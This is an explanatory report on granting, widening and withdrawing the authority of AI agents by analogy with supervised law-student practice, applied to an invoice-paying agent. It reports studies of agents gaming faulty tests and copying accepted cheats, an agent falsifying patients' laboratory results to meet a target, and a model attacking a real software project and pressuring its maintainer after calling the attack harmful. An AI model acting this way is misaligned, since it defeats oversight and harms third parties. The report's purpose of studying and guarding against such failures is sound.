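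The portfolio route has no pass rate comparable to the bar exam's, because a candidate whose work the examiners find "not qualified" can submit more until enough of it qualifies. Oregon State Bar's *Exam Results* (2025) shows that 270 of 362 people (74.5%) passed the July 2025 bar exam, and its *Exam Results* (2026) shows that 43 of 103 (41.7%) passed in February 2026. The portfolio admission figures also don't measure how well the 49 lawyers have served their clients since.

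Oregon separates supervising from grading. The Oregon Board of Bar Examiners' *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Regulations for Portfolio Submission and Grading* (2025) require examiners to agree on standards by marking sample work, then grade the portfolios against published criteria. Two examiners read each piece of writing where feasible. Candidates must submit work in at least two grading sessions, so they get feedback before the last session.

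One candidate's story shows why outside graders matter. *New Pathways to Practice* (Pampena, 2026) describes Bayley Rea, who had failed the bar exam and finished the portfolio in about seven months at a small-town law firm. Her supervisor, Molly Tucker Hasenbank, estimated that supervising her was like carrying one and a half times a normal caseload, with more teaching at the start and more reviewing later. The firm had trouble attracting lawyers and hoped Rea would stay, which she did. It therefore had good reason to supervise her well, but also an interest in seeing her pass. The invoice company has the same mixed motives about its agent, but it has no outside board of examiners to grade the agent's work.

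The regulations also require a candidate who builds a document on a template or on text composed by AI to submit the source, so that graders can judge what the candidate added. The company should score each draft as the agent left it, without the clerks' corrections, so that the agent doesn't get credit for their work.

But an operator shouldn't copy the portfolio itself. Candidates choose which pieces to submit and can replace the ones that fail, so a finished portfolio shows that someone can do competent work, not how often they do. For an agent that makes hundreds of payments a day, how often it makes mistakes matters most.

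### The Digital Apprentice's promotion rule

Most published schemes define levels of autonomy but not the criteria for moving an agent between them. The Digital Apprentice, which Weber and Taneja of Pheo Inc proposed in June 2026, has an explicit formula for this. An agent begins each skill by only observing. It then drafts work in isolation, and a person reviews everything. At the next tier, it prepares work for execution and a person approves it. At the highest tier, it acts alone under monitoring. Each skill has its own tier, so the invoice agent could be trusted to match orders while still learning to classify expenses.

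The move from observing to drafting needs only a person's authorisation. Each later promotion works as follows:

1. Software divides the agent's work on one skill into windows of equal size that do not overlap.
2. It calculates a correction rate for each window, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct.
3. The latest rate must be at or below a set threshold.
4. The latest rate must also be lower than the rate three windows earlier.
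5. If the operator has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the latest outputs must reach a minimum quality score.
6. A person must record an explicit authorisation. The agent can't promote itself.

Suppose the invoice company measures the correction rate over each day's 400 drafts and sets the threshold at 1%. Over four days, clerks correct 12, 9, 6 and 3 drafts. The fourth day's rate is 0.75%, which is below both the threshold and the first day's 3%. The agent therefore qualifies for wider authority, and a person decides whether to grant it.

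The comparison with an earlier window can give the wrong result. An agent that needed no corrections on any of the four days would fail, because zero is not lower than zero. An agent that was not improving could also pass by luck. If its true rate stayed at 0.75%, the fourth day would still look better than the first about 42% of the time. Requiring improvement makes some sense for the Digital Apprentice, which stores people's corrections and uses them in later work. For an agent that does not learn on the job, the company should drop the comparison and rely on the threshold.

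Weber and Taneja do not give values for the threshold or the window size, though the choice matters a great deal. They recognise that a low correction rate may only mean the reviewer is inattentive, and they recommend planting errors like the ones internal audit gives Pritchard.

The pilot measured the quality of written advice and did not test promotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and one AI model scored another's answers on six qualities, such as whether the advice was realistic. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1 after the system organised an expert's methods into reference material. When the topics changed, the score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it to 0.957. The pilot therefore provides no evidence that agents promoted under the formula make fewer mistakes than agents promoted in some other way or agents that were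 not promoted.

### Authority under a ceiling

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, published in November 2026, replaces the ladder with a calculation that the system repeats as circumstances change. The person or organisation that delegates the work sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and the system works out how much of that authority the current evidence supports. New evidence can widen the agent's permissions up to the ceiling, but only the person or organisation with the right to raise the ceiling can do so.

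The proposal is to check whether each piece of evidence is still valid and whether it applies to the present situation. If a trading agent performed well in a calm market and prices then start swinging wildly, the test result is still valid, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade without approval. The invoice company could apply the same checks. If it starts buying from Japan, the agent's good record with British suppliers will still be accurate, but it will be weak evidence of how well the agent will read Japanese invoices.

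A ceiling on an agent's authority protects against gradual, unnoticed expansion. The paper credits the same basic structure to an earlier proposal called Earned Authority, in which an agent needs specified evidence to gain authority below a fixed limit but can lose it freely. Neither proposal determines how much evidence is enough. In the November proposal, the operator's policy sets that threshold, so a lax policy would grant broad permissions even if the audit trail looked thorough.

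The proposal also allows wider authority to take effect without a new human decision each time, if the policy permits it, whereas The Digital Apprentice always requires one. For payments, the human decision is worth keeping, since promotions are rare and a few hours' delay does little harm. The prototype offers limited reassurance either way, because its tests covered only one trading system connected to a simulated broker. They checked whether the software applied its rules correctly, including restoring authority after evidence returned, but not whether the agent deserved that authority.

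### How much a clean record proves

The earlier reasoning that 300 clean results support only an error rate below 1% applies to a record of any length. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and payments are independent of each other, the chance of *n* clean payments in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because at any higher rate a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

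Stronger claims need much longer records, and the time depends on how many payments someone can check.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean payments needed | At 400 checked a day | At 60 checked a day | Bad payments still possible at 400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | Under 1 day | 5 days | 4 a day |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 7.5 days | 50 days | 2 in a five-day week |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 75 days | 500 days | 1 every 25 days |

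The 60-a-day column is the realistic one for level 2, because Pritchard has to approve each payment and carefully reviews only 60 a day. This supervision makes the early stage safe but slows the collection of evidence, which would take 500 working days, or about two years. The company would probably have replaced the model long before then.

The company must fix the number of payments in advance and count every mistake among them, rather than wait for a clean run. If it promotes the agent after 300 correct payments in a row and restarts the count after every mistake, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% will eventually pass by luck. On average this takes about 1,940 payments, which is less than five days at 400 a day. Letting a candidate replace failed work has the same effect. One failure in the fixed sample does not rule out promotion, but it raises the upper bound on the failure rate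 from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1% would then take about 474 payments.

Real payments are also correlated, because most suppliers send the same layout every month and an agent that reads a layout correctly once will usually do so again. In the extreme case, where the agent gets each supplier either always right or always wrong, 30,000 payments to 500 suppliers amount to only 500 trials. A clean record would then show that the agent fails on fewer than 0.6% of layouts, not on fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments. The agent could easily still fail on the next new supplier's layout.

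A failure rate also gives a £20 mistake the same weight as a £90,000 one. If the company receives a serious attempt at invoice fraud twice a year, a 15-week trial has a better than even chance of including none. The agent could finish with 30,000 clean payments and no evidence about how it handles fraud. Internal audit can provide some of that evidence by submitting forged invoices, but the company still needs its payment limits for the attacks that the auditors did not think of.

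The record also omits mistakes that nobody noticed. If Pritchard catches only half of the agent's errors because of approval fatigue, the true bound is twice the one calculated from the record. The company can roughly correct for this by planting errors and dividing the bound by the share of them that Pritchard catches. Some mistakes surface only when a supplier complains, so audit should wait several weeks before declaring a payment clean. As in the tests before deployment, any overreach counts as a failure even if the payment was correct.

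### When the conditions change

All these calculations assume that the agent will keep working as it did during the trial. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that this assumption can fail badly even when the model doesn't change. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

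When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An operator that had tested the agent only alone would have seen a fairly good record and greatly underestimated how often the agent would cheat after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted.

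Agents could also keep cheating after the example was gone. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, which suggests that an operator can remove much of the example's influence by starting a new session. Cheating did not always carry over. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, where the system never marked a cheat as accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

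Marking a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat copied the approach. Warnings worked better in some settings. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning and to 2 after a second warning. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, most agents still cheated after a single warning.

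Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates are little evidence of how often agents would cheat when handling invoices. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But the experiments show that an agent with a good record from working alone may not keep it once it can read other agents' work.

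A purchasing agent might once have split a large bill into small payments to avoid an approval, and the payment tool might have let them through. If the invoice agent can read that history, it has an example of a forbidden method that worked. The company should keep a copy of such examples for audit but delete them from any shared log the agents read, because labeling them "rejected" may not be enough to stop agents from imitating them. It should also word the agents' instructions carefully. In Vaid's study, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. "Any payment that passes the checks is approved" could have a similar effect.

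The agent earns its record at level 2 while a person reviews every payment, but promotion to level 3 ends that review for most payments. Massachusetts accepts a similar change in conditions when it lets the supervising attorney stay in the office. An operator can reduce the difference by making the two situations look alike to the agent. For example, the payment tool could return "submitted" whether a payment goes out immediately or waits for Pritchard. The company could then release a random fifth of small payments without prior approval, check all of them afterwards, and compare their error rate with that of the rest before releasing more.

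### Prescriptions and driverless cars

Public authorities have already used staged permission for automated systems whose mistakes can injure people. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system could renew that class without a physician reviewing each one.

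Counting renewals separately for each class of medicine is sensible, because success with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of success with antidepressants. The number of renewals is less reassuring, because even if all 250 in a class were correct, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2%. A dangerous mistake that occurred once in 1,000 renewals would have about a 78% chance of not appearing among them. The case for the pilot therefore has to rest partly on other protections, such as limiting it to medicines that a clinician has already prescribed and excluding commonly abused drugs.

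California divides permission for driverless cars more finely. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing with nobody at the wheel, and public use. To charge passengers for rides, a company also needs approval from a separate regulator, the Public Utilities Commission. The invoice company can only imitate this separation by dividing the decisions between its own departments.

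In April 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. By the same calculation, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that a car crashes less than about once in 17,000 miles. There is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so demonstrating a lower death rate from miles alone would take about 240 million miles without a death. A mileage threshold can reveal a system that fails often, but regulators need other evidence, such as crash reports, simulations and near misses, to judge the risk of rare disasters.

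Both schemes use a round number as the threshold, and neither number is based on the harm the authority is trying to prevent. An operator can often set a better one because it knows the consequences of its mistakes.

### Moving the invoice agent to level 3

The agent must first reach level 2, which it cannot do yet because it tried nine forbidden shortcuts in its conduct test. Accurate drafts do not make up for this, however many it produces. The company should change the instructions or the model, repeat the test with new tasks, and give the agent a payment tool only if it stops trying the shortcuts.

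Level 3 would let the agent make small payments without approval. If Pritchard samples 40 of the 340 small payments each day instead of approving them all, the company saves five hours of work, or £125 a day at an invented cost of £25 an hour. The small payments total about £68,000, so permanently losing more than about 0.18% of that money would cancel the saving. This gives the company a reason for its threshold, because it needs evidence that the failure rate is below 0.18%.

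Pritchard catches 90% of planted errors, so the company has to allow for missed errors. A trial that permits no mistakes would take about 1,800 payments, or 30 working days at 60 a day, and a good agent that fails once in 2,000 payments would pass it only 44% of the time. The company chooses a longer trial that permits one mistake and takes about 2,900 payments, or 49 working days. The same agent would pass that trial about 63% of the time.

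| Condition for level 3 | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Payments counted | 2,900 small payments, which software selects at random |
| Mistakes allowed | One, counted six weeks after the last payment |
| Overreach | None |
| New layouts | At least 500 suppliers in the sample |
| Fraud test | 100 forged invoices, with the agent's results reported separately |
| Reviewer | Pritchard catches at least 90% of planted errors during the trial |
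| Configuration | Unchanged throughout; a new model version restarts the count |
| First step | One-fifth of small payments go out without approval for a month |
| Decision | Internal audit confirms the results and the finance director authorises the change |

The 0.18% threshold accounts only for the company's own money. It would permit about three wrong payments a week, and a small supplier left waiting for its money could miss payroll. The finance director may reasonably demand a lower error rate for suppliers that depend heavily on the company, or keep requiring approval for their payments.

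Pritchard should be able to veto the agent's promotion but not grant it. Nobody knows the agent's work better, but Pritchard is also the only person who would get back five hours a day if it were promoted.

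## Narrowing or withdrawing authority

Massachusetts and California make a student's authority temporary from the start, so it usually ends without anyone proving the student did something wrong. The invoice company can set the same kind of limit on its agent's authority. It also needs a much faster way to withdraw that authority, because the agent handles 2,000 invoices in a working week.

### How a student's authority ends

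In Massachusetts, certification expires immediately when a student leaves the placement named in the application, goes on academic probation or drops out of law school. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court requires a student who leaves a placement early to notify the clerk and the court and withdraw from every case within seven days. If the supervising attorney leaves but the student stays, the attorney's notice must name a replacement. Certification doesn't transfer to a different placement, so the dean has to submit a new application for a student who moves.

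A judge can respond to a student's poor work in court by limiting the student's part in that case, but the student can still appear in others. Poor work is not among the reasons a student's authority expires. A lawyer who fails to train or supervise a student can lose the right to supervise.

Under the Supreme Court of California's order, the State Bar can revoke a student's certification for breaking any applicable rule, and the revocation takes effect one day after the student receives notice. The student then has 15 days to request reconsideration, with all arguments and evidence attached, and the State Bar has 60 days to answer. The rule makes no provision for practising in the meantime. A student who uses all 15 days could wait 75 days for an answer, even if the State Bar decides that it made a mistake.

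Most student certifications end without anyone having to withdraw them. In California, a certification lasts only for a stated period and only while an approved attorney is supervising the student. By contrast, a software password or access key usually keeps working until somebody cancels it.

### Expiry and automatic demotion

The company can reverse that default by giving its agent a payment key that lasts one working day. Each morning, software issues a new key only if the certificate has not expired, the agent's configuration matches the certificate, and Pritchard or a deputy is on duty. The payment tool checks the configuration again at every payment, because the model can change during the day. If any check fails, the agent drops to level 1, where it can read and draft but not pay.

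Some problems appear while all those conditions still hold, so the company also needs triggers for demotion. Weber and Taneja make demotion easier than promotion. Software automatically demotes the agent on a skill once people are correcting too large a share of its work or the work looks too unfamiliar. They measure corrections as a rate so that ordinary mistakes don't keep moving the agent up and down.

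They don't say what the rate should be, and at level 3 the company has little data for calculating one. Pritchard checks 40 of the 340 small payments each day and catches 90% of the mistakes among them. Suppose a good agent gets one payment in 2,000 wrong and a faulty one gets one in 50 wrong. If the company demotes an agent whenever Pritchard catches a mistake, the good agent will be demoted through bad luck about every 11 weeks, and the faulty one will make about nine wrong payments before it is demoted. If the company waits until he catches two mistakes within five working days, the good agent will be demoted only about every two and a half years, but the faulty one will make about 19 wrong payments.

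The second trigger is reasonable for misread totals but too slow for fraud. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that an operator might only record an isolated minor anomaly but act at once on credible evidence of something severe. The company could therefore demote the agent immediately for any overreach or any payment on a forged invoice. It should also demote the agent if Pritchard starts missing planted errors, even though the agent has done nothing wrong. A student can likewise lose the authority to practice when their supervisor leaves.

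Weber and Taneja distinguish three reasons a correction rate might rise: the agent has got worse, the expert's own methods have changed, or the marking standard has changed. If the company introduces new expense codes in April, for example, clerks will correct drafts that would have been right in March. The agent then needs new instructions, and the company needs to recalculate the old rates before comparing them with the new ones.

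### Stopping and undoing work

Cancelling the key may not stop payments that the agent has already queued. The continuous authorisation proposal handles this by numbering each state of the agent's authority. In its example, a trading agent queues an order under number 41. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the number becomes 42. The software that was about to submit the order rejects it because it carries the old number. The prototype did this with a simulated broker.

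If Pritchard returns the invoice agent to level 2 at 10:05, the 30 payments it queued at 10:00 should fail and go to Pritchard for approval. The agent's authority has to be checked at the last step the company controls, because after that only the bank can stop the money. Clerks should take the held invoices in order of due date to protect suppliers from late payment. Massachusetts protects clients in a similar way, by requiring a judge who limits a student to postpone the case if the client needs more time.

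Undoing finished work is harder. Clerks can reverse accounts entries from the log and ask the bank to recall a payment, but nobody can recall private information that the agent has emailed to a stranger. The company should review the agent's work back to the last date when it had good evidence that the agent was working properly, which may be well before the first complaint. Each day at level 3 leaves 300 small payments that Pritchard never checked, and checking them at a minute each takes about five hours.

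In Weber and Taneja's scheme, an agent must pass the promotion test again and get a new human authorisation to regain a level. The company should also require an explanation of the failure and a new test that reproduces it. Unlike a suspended student, the agent loses nothing by waiting, so it needs no right to a quick decision. But needless demotions cost money, and staff who tire of them may loosen the triggers. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends reporting permissions that wrongly survived a change, permissions that ended unnecessarily, and the cost of reauthorising the agent.

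### Whether an updated agent is the same agent

An agent can keep its name, login, instructions and memory while a different model takes over the work.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested how much those constant parts preserve. They gave three open-weight models the same description of a rule-following assistant and the same invented memories of resisting pressure. Across 5,760 runs, some without the description and memories, the models faced choices about workplace rules in 12 regulated fields, often under pressure to break them. With the description and memories, Gemma 4 followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 94.5% and GLM 5.3 Flash in 93.8%. The effect of swapping models was statistically significant between Gemma and GLM, barely significant between Gemma and DeepSeek, and not significant between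 DeepSeek and GLM.

Before each scenario, every model strongly committed to following the rules, so an operator learns almost nothing by asking a new model whether it will. Adding a note that the agent had new infrastructure but the same values also made no clear difference. These tests swapped one developer's model for another's, which is probably more disruptive than most updates.

Newer versions of a product can also behave worse than older ones. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave agents performance targets that were easiest to meet by breaking a rule. One agent rewrote 25 patients' laboratory results so that a clinical trial could reach its recruitment target. Newer models broke the rules more often than their predecessors in four product families and less often in five.

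Even an update that improves average performance can introduce new mistakes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, upgrading from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash made 2.3% of individual judgments worse, an unusually low figure among the updates studied. A similar rate on invoices would mean about nine new mistakes a day.

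An agent's performance can decline even when its model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around the company's models. One lowered the default reasoning setting, and Anthropic reversed it about a month later. Another contained a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The third added an instruction to keep answers short, which passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. An operator that recertified its agent only when the model changed would have missed all three.

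An agent's memory complicates testing further. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) finds that a replacement model performs differently when it inherits its predecessor's full history than when it starts fresh, although the difference shrinks after compaction. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tested whether one model could use memory written by another. Kang and colleagues report that records with fixed fields transferred reliably, while free-text notes shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the direction of the switch. The company should therefore test a new model with the notes it will inherit, or delete the notes.

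In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, which sets out the Earned Authority proposal, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose that the person granting a permission list in advance the changes to the agent that will leave it in force. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the agent's next action would be harmless. The operator therefore doesn't have to settle whether an updated agent is "the same". Zhang and Zhang offer no measurements, but their approach avoids the problems of two simpler rules. Cancelling permission after every altered byte would stop the agent constantly, while cancelling it only when the list of tools changes would leave it in force after the model was replaced.

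For the invoice agent, any change to the configuration ends the certificate, but the requirements for a new one can vary:

| Change | Effect on authority |
|---|---|
| New model version or reasoning setting | No payments until it passes a retest, then four weeks at level 2 |
| New wording in the instructions | The old wording stays in use until the new wording passes a retest, then one week at level 2 |
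| New function in an existing tool | The function stays blocked until audit has tested it |
| New kind of work, such as invoices from Japan | Level 1 for that work only |
| Fault in the payment limits, approvals or log | All payments stop until audit confirms the repair |

Several small changes can together produce an agent that nobody would have approved in one step. The certificate's expiry date helps because it forces a complete review, even if every change passed its own retest.

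### What each response costs

The strictest published proposals require full recertification after a change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would require a developer to repeat the whole procedure to keep the certificate if the agent or its working environment changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent as soon as its model version changes, discard the old record of its normal behaviour, and allow no exceptions for the two highest-risk tiers.

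The company can estimate the cost of each option from its earlier figures. Level 3 saves it £125 a day. The trial takes 49 working days, and the audit includes another six-week wait for late complaints.

| Response | Working days below level 3 | Savings lost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recertification | 79 | £9,875 | Another update may arrive before it ends |
| Partial retest | 2 | £250 | It misses problems that the old cases don't contain |
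| Four weeks at level 2 | 20 | £2,500 | Pritchard may tire of approving payments |

If the developer replaced its model every three months and the agent needed full recertification each time, it would never get back to level 3. A partial retest is much quicker because the company can run the new version overnight on the 2,900 invoices whose correct results it knows after the first trial. If the new version makes no mistakes, its failure rate on similar invoices is probably below about 0.1%.

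The company should run the whole set, not only the invoices that an update seems likely to affect. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, that reliably identified the cases an update made worse. Retests of conduct are weaker evidence than retests of accuracy, because they contain fewer cases and the model may recognise them. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in the 40 scenarios that Li, Fung and colleagues built, but they calculate that its true failure rate across such scenarios could be as high as 8.81%.

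A retest followed by four weeks at level 2 is therefore a sensible compromise. Pritchard can carefully review 1,200 new payments in that time, while clerks handle the rest. If the developer still offers the old version, the company can keep using it during the retest and lose nothing. Going back to the old version later is also a change and can make more individual results worse than the upgrade did. If the company does go back, it should restore the whole certified configuration, including the old instructions, not just the old model.

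### One failure and many copies

When a student mishandles a hearing, the other students in the clinic keep their certifications, because one student's mistake is little evidence about the others. But copies of an agent share a model, instructions and tools, so a weakness in one is probably present in all. Suppose a software firm sells the same invoice agent to 50 companies, and the agent pays a certain kind of forged invoice 80% of the time. A fraudster who succeeds once can send the invoice to all 50 and expect about 40 payments.

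Student practice does have one kind of shared failure. If a California attorney loses the right to supervise, every student who depends on that attorney must stop practicing, whatever the quality of their own work.

The same test of a shared cause works for agents. If the failure came from the model or the standard instructions, it counts against every copy. If it came from one company's notes or a badly connected tool, it may not. A model's output also varies from run to run, so one bad payment could be a rare error. Running the same invoice through the configuration 20 times will usually distinguish a rare error from a recurring one. In the meantime, the software firm should warn all its customers and have their agents hold similar invoices, which is much less disruptive than suspending every copy. Zhang and Zhang say their proposal does not solve the problem of authority across a population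 of agents.

### The day after an update

Suppose the invoice agent has reached level 3 when its developer announces that it will retire the old model version on Monday. The company retests the new version over the weekend, finds no new mistakes and, to save £2,500, skips the four weeks at level 2. On Tuesday the agent pays £940 to a packaging firm that Pritchard approved as a supplier in the spring. The invoice matches a real order, so the payment tool allows the payment. But the goods never arrived, and the agent's instructions require it to query any invoice without a delivery record. On Wednesday morning the warehouse asks where the goods are, and nobody answers the supplier's phone.

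Pritchard first returns the agent to level 1, which also stops the payments in its queue. A clerk asks the bank to recall the £940. Audit then searches all payments since the update for missing delivery records, which software can do in minutes.

The timing suggests that the update caused the payment but doesn't prove it. Audit runs the invoice through each version 20 times, with the same notes the agent had on Tuesday. If Audit can no longer run the old version, the developer or the software firm may still be able to.

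If the old version pays the invoice in one test run and the new version pays it in 16, the update is almost certainly responsible, and every company using the new configuration needs a warning. If both versions pay it in most runs, the weakness is older than the update. Going back to the old version would not help, and auditors would have to search every payment since the agent first reached level 3. If neither version pays it, the original payment may have been a rare slip, or the test may have left out something that mattered on Tuesday.

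The £940 loss alone would not have justified spending £2,500 on four weeks of approvals, but the larger risk is that the same trick keeps working. Normal small payments total £68,000 a day against a limit of £80,000, so fraudsters using several approved suppliers could take up to £12,000 a day, or £60,000 in a week, without exceeding the limit. If Pritchard's approvals would prevent that loss, they are worth their cost whenever an update has more than about a 4% chance of causing it. The company doesn't know the actual chance, but evidence from other updates gives it little reason to assume the chance is below 4%.

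Before the agent can make payments again, the company should add a delivery check to the payment tool, so that the check no longer depends on the model following an instruction. Audit adds invoices for undelivered goods to its fraud test and runs the full retest. The agent then spends four weeks at level 2, and the finance director must sign a new authorisation before it returns to level 3.

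## Answering for harm when the agent has no professional duties

New checks may prevent another payment like the £940 one, but someone still has to answer for the harm an agent does. A law student who harms a client through misconduct has broken a professional duty, and a named lawyer is also responsible for the work. The invoice agent has no professional duties and no career to lose, which is a serious objection to copying student practice for agents at all.

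### What a student owes

Students who represent clients take on most of a lawyer's duties. They must be competent to handle the matter, keep the client's information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. They must also be honest with the court and refuse to help with fraud, no matter who asks.

These duties can conflict. Suppose a tenant asks a student to tell the Housing Court that the tenant paid the rent in March, when both know this is false. The student owes the tenant loyalty and confidentiality but cannot tell the lie, even if the supervising attorney says to go ahead.

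Part of the supervising attorney's job is to notice such trouble early. A judge can restrict the student's role, and in California the State Bar can revoke the certification. The largest penalty may come later, when state bar authorities review the student's character before admitting them as a lawyer. A student who had lied to a judge would have to explain it to them. By then the student has spent years on a law degree, often with borrowed money, so the review gives students a reason to behave even when no one is watching.

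The review is an incomplete safeguard because it can cover only misconduct that comes to light. Chadwick warns that badly supervised students may learn bad habits, such as disregarding fair procedure, and may expose themselves to ethics complaints or malpractice claims. Student prosecutors are a particular worry because prosecutors have wide discretion and must disclose certain evidence to the defence.

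### The ABA's rules on supervision

States base their own rules for lawyers on the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Rule 5.1, a lawyer who supervises another lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows the rules. The supervisor is responsible for a violation if they ordered it or knowingly approved it, or if they learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for lawyers who supervise non-lawyers, such as paralegals.

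Chadwick argues that student practice fits neither Rule 5.1 nor Rule 5.3. Rule 5.1 assumes that the supervised person has a licence and exercises independent professional judgment, and Rule 5.3 assumes that the person is not practising law, but a certified student practises law without a licence. State student practice rules partly fill this gap. California's, for example, require supervising attorneys to accept professional responsibility for the student's work.

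AI fits more naturally under Rule 5.3, as a form of non-lawyer help. ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to their use of generative AI and places no duties on the software. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of a tool's abilities and limits, protect confidential information, and check the output as closely as the tool and the task require. Managing lawyers must also set policies for its use.

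An agent that acts for a lawyer is harder to fit into this scheme than a tool that drafts text for the lawyer to read. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, describes a draft advisory opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Under the draft, lawyers should also tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with the lawyer. A Florida Bar ethics committee is due to vote on the draft in the week of 7 December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

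California lets students who have completed one year of law school take depositions and negotiate under supervision. The Florida draft would bar AI agents from doing either, no matter how closely a lawyer supervised them. It treats judgment as something lawyers cannot delegate to software, even though courts let them delegate some of it to students.

Other recent work also focuses on the lawyer. A New York City Bar Association committee concluded that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment" and wants the Model Rules to cover its use, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* that the law firm Holland & Knight counts California among the first states to explicitly regulate how lawyers use generative AI.

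IAALS's *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* suggests a much smaller change than licensing the AI itself, as has been proposed for clinical AI. For legal tools that serve the public directly, regulators would adopt policies against prosecuting responsible providers for unauthorised practice. Consumers would get a certified tool and a named party who answers for bad advice only if regulators required both in exchange for not prosecuting.

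### Duties, penalties and commitment

An agent may have no legal duties, no personal stake in penalties, and no reliable commitment to the rules it can state. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

Legal duties are the simplest to supply, at least in principle. *Law-Following AI* (2025) notes that the law ultimately directs its commands at human beings, even when it regulates companies. It proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. A legislature could do this, but the statute alone would not change what any agent does.

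Penalties are harder to apply to AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt explains that the law controls human agents partly through the threat of dismissal, fines, imprisonment or a damaged reputation. These threats may not influence software. A developer could try to design an agent that responds to them, but an agent designed to protect its own money would have a conflict of interest with its owner, and one designed to protect its own freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt adds that the problem with AI agents is often a lack of competence, not of motivation, and a fine would not help an agent that cannot read a blurred invoice.

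An agent with no interest in avoiding penalties could still be safe if it reliably followed its rules. Many models can explain their rules well. A test that went wrong in July 2026 led to some of the best evidence on whether they also follow them.

### Saying that an attack is harmful and attacking anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately ran its tests under permissive conditions, with internet access on and some safety filters off, to see what the models could do.

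According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected with the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

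During the test, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated. If that was an honest mistake, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in a simulation with no internet connection. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work, along with as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let it continue the task or asked it questions about the situation.

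With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it outright not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

That last result supports writing limits down, since an explicit ban stopped most of the attacks that facts about a real victim had not stopped. Some attacks still got through, so an operator shouldn't rely on the ban alone. With only 25 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The ban was tested in a summary, and it might work better in the agent's main instructions, where an operator would normally put it.

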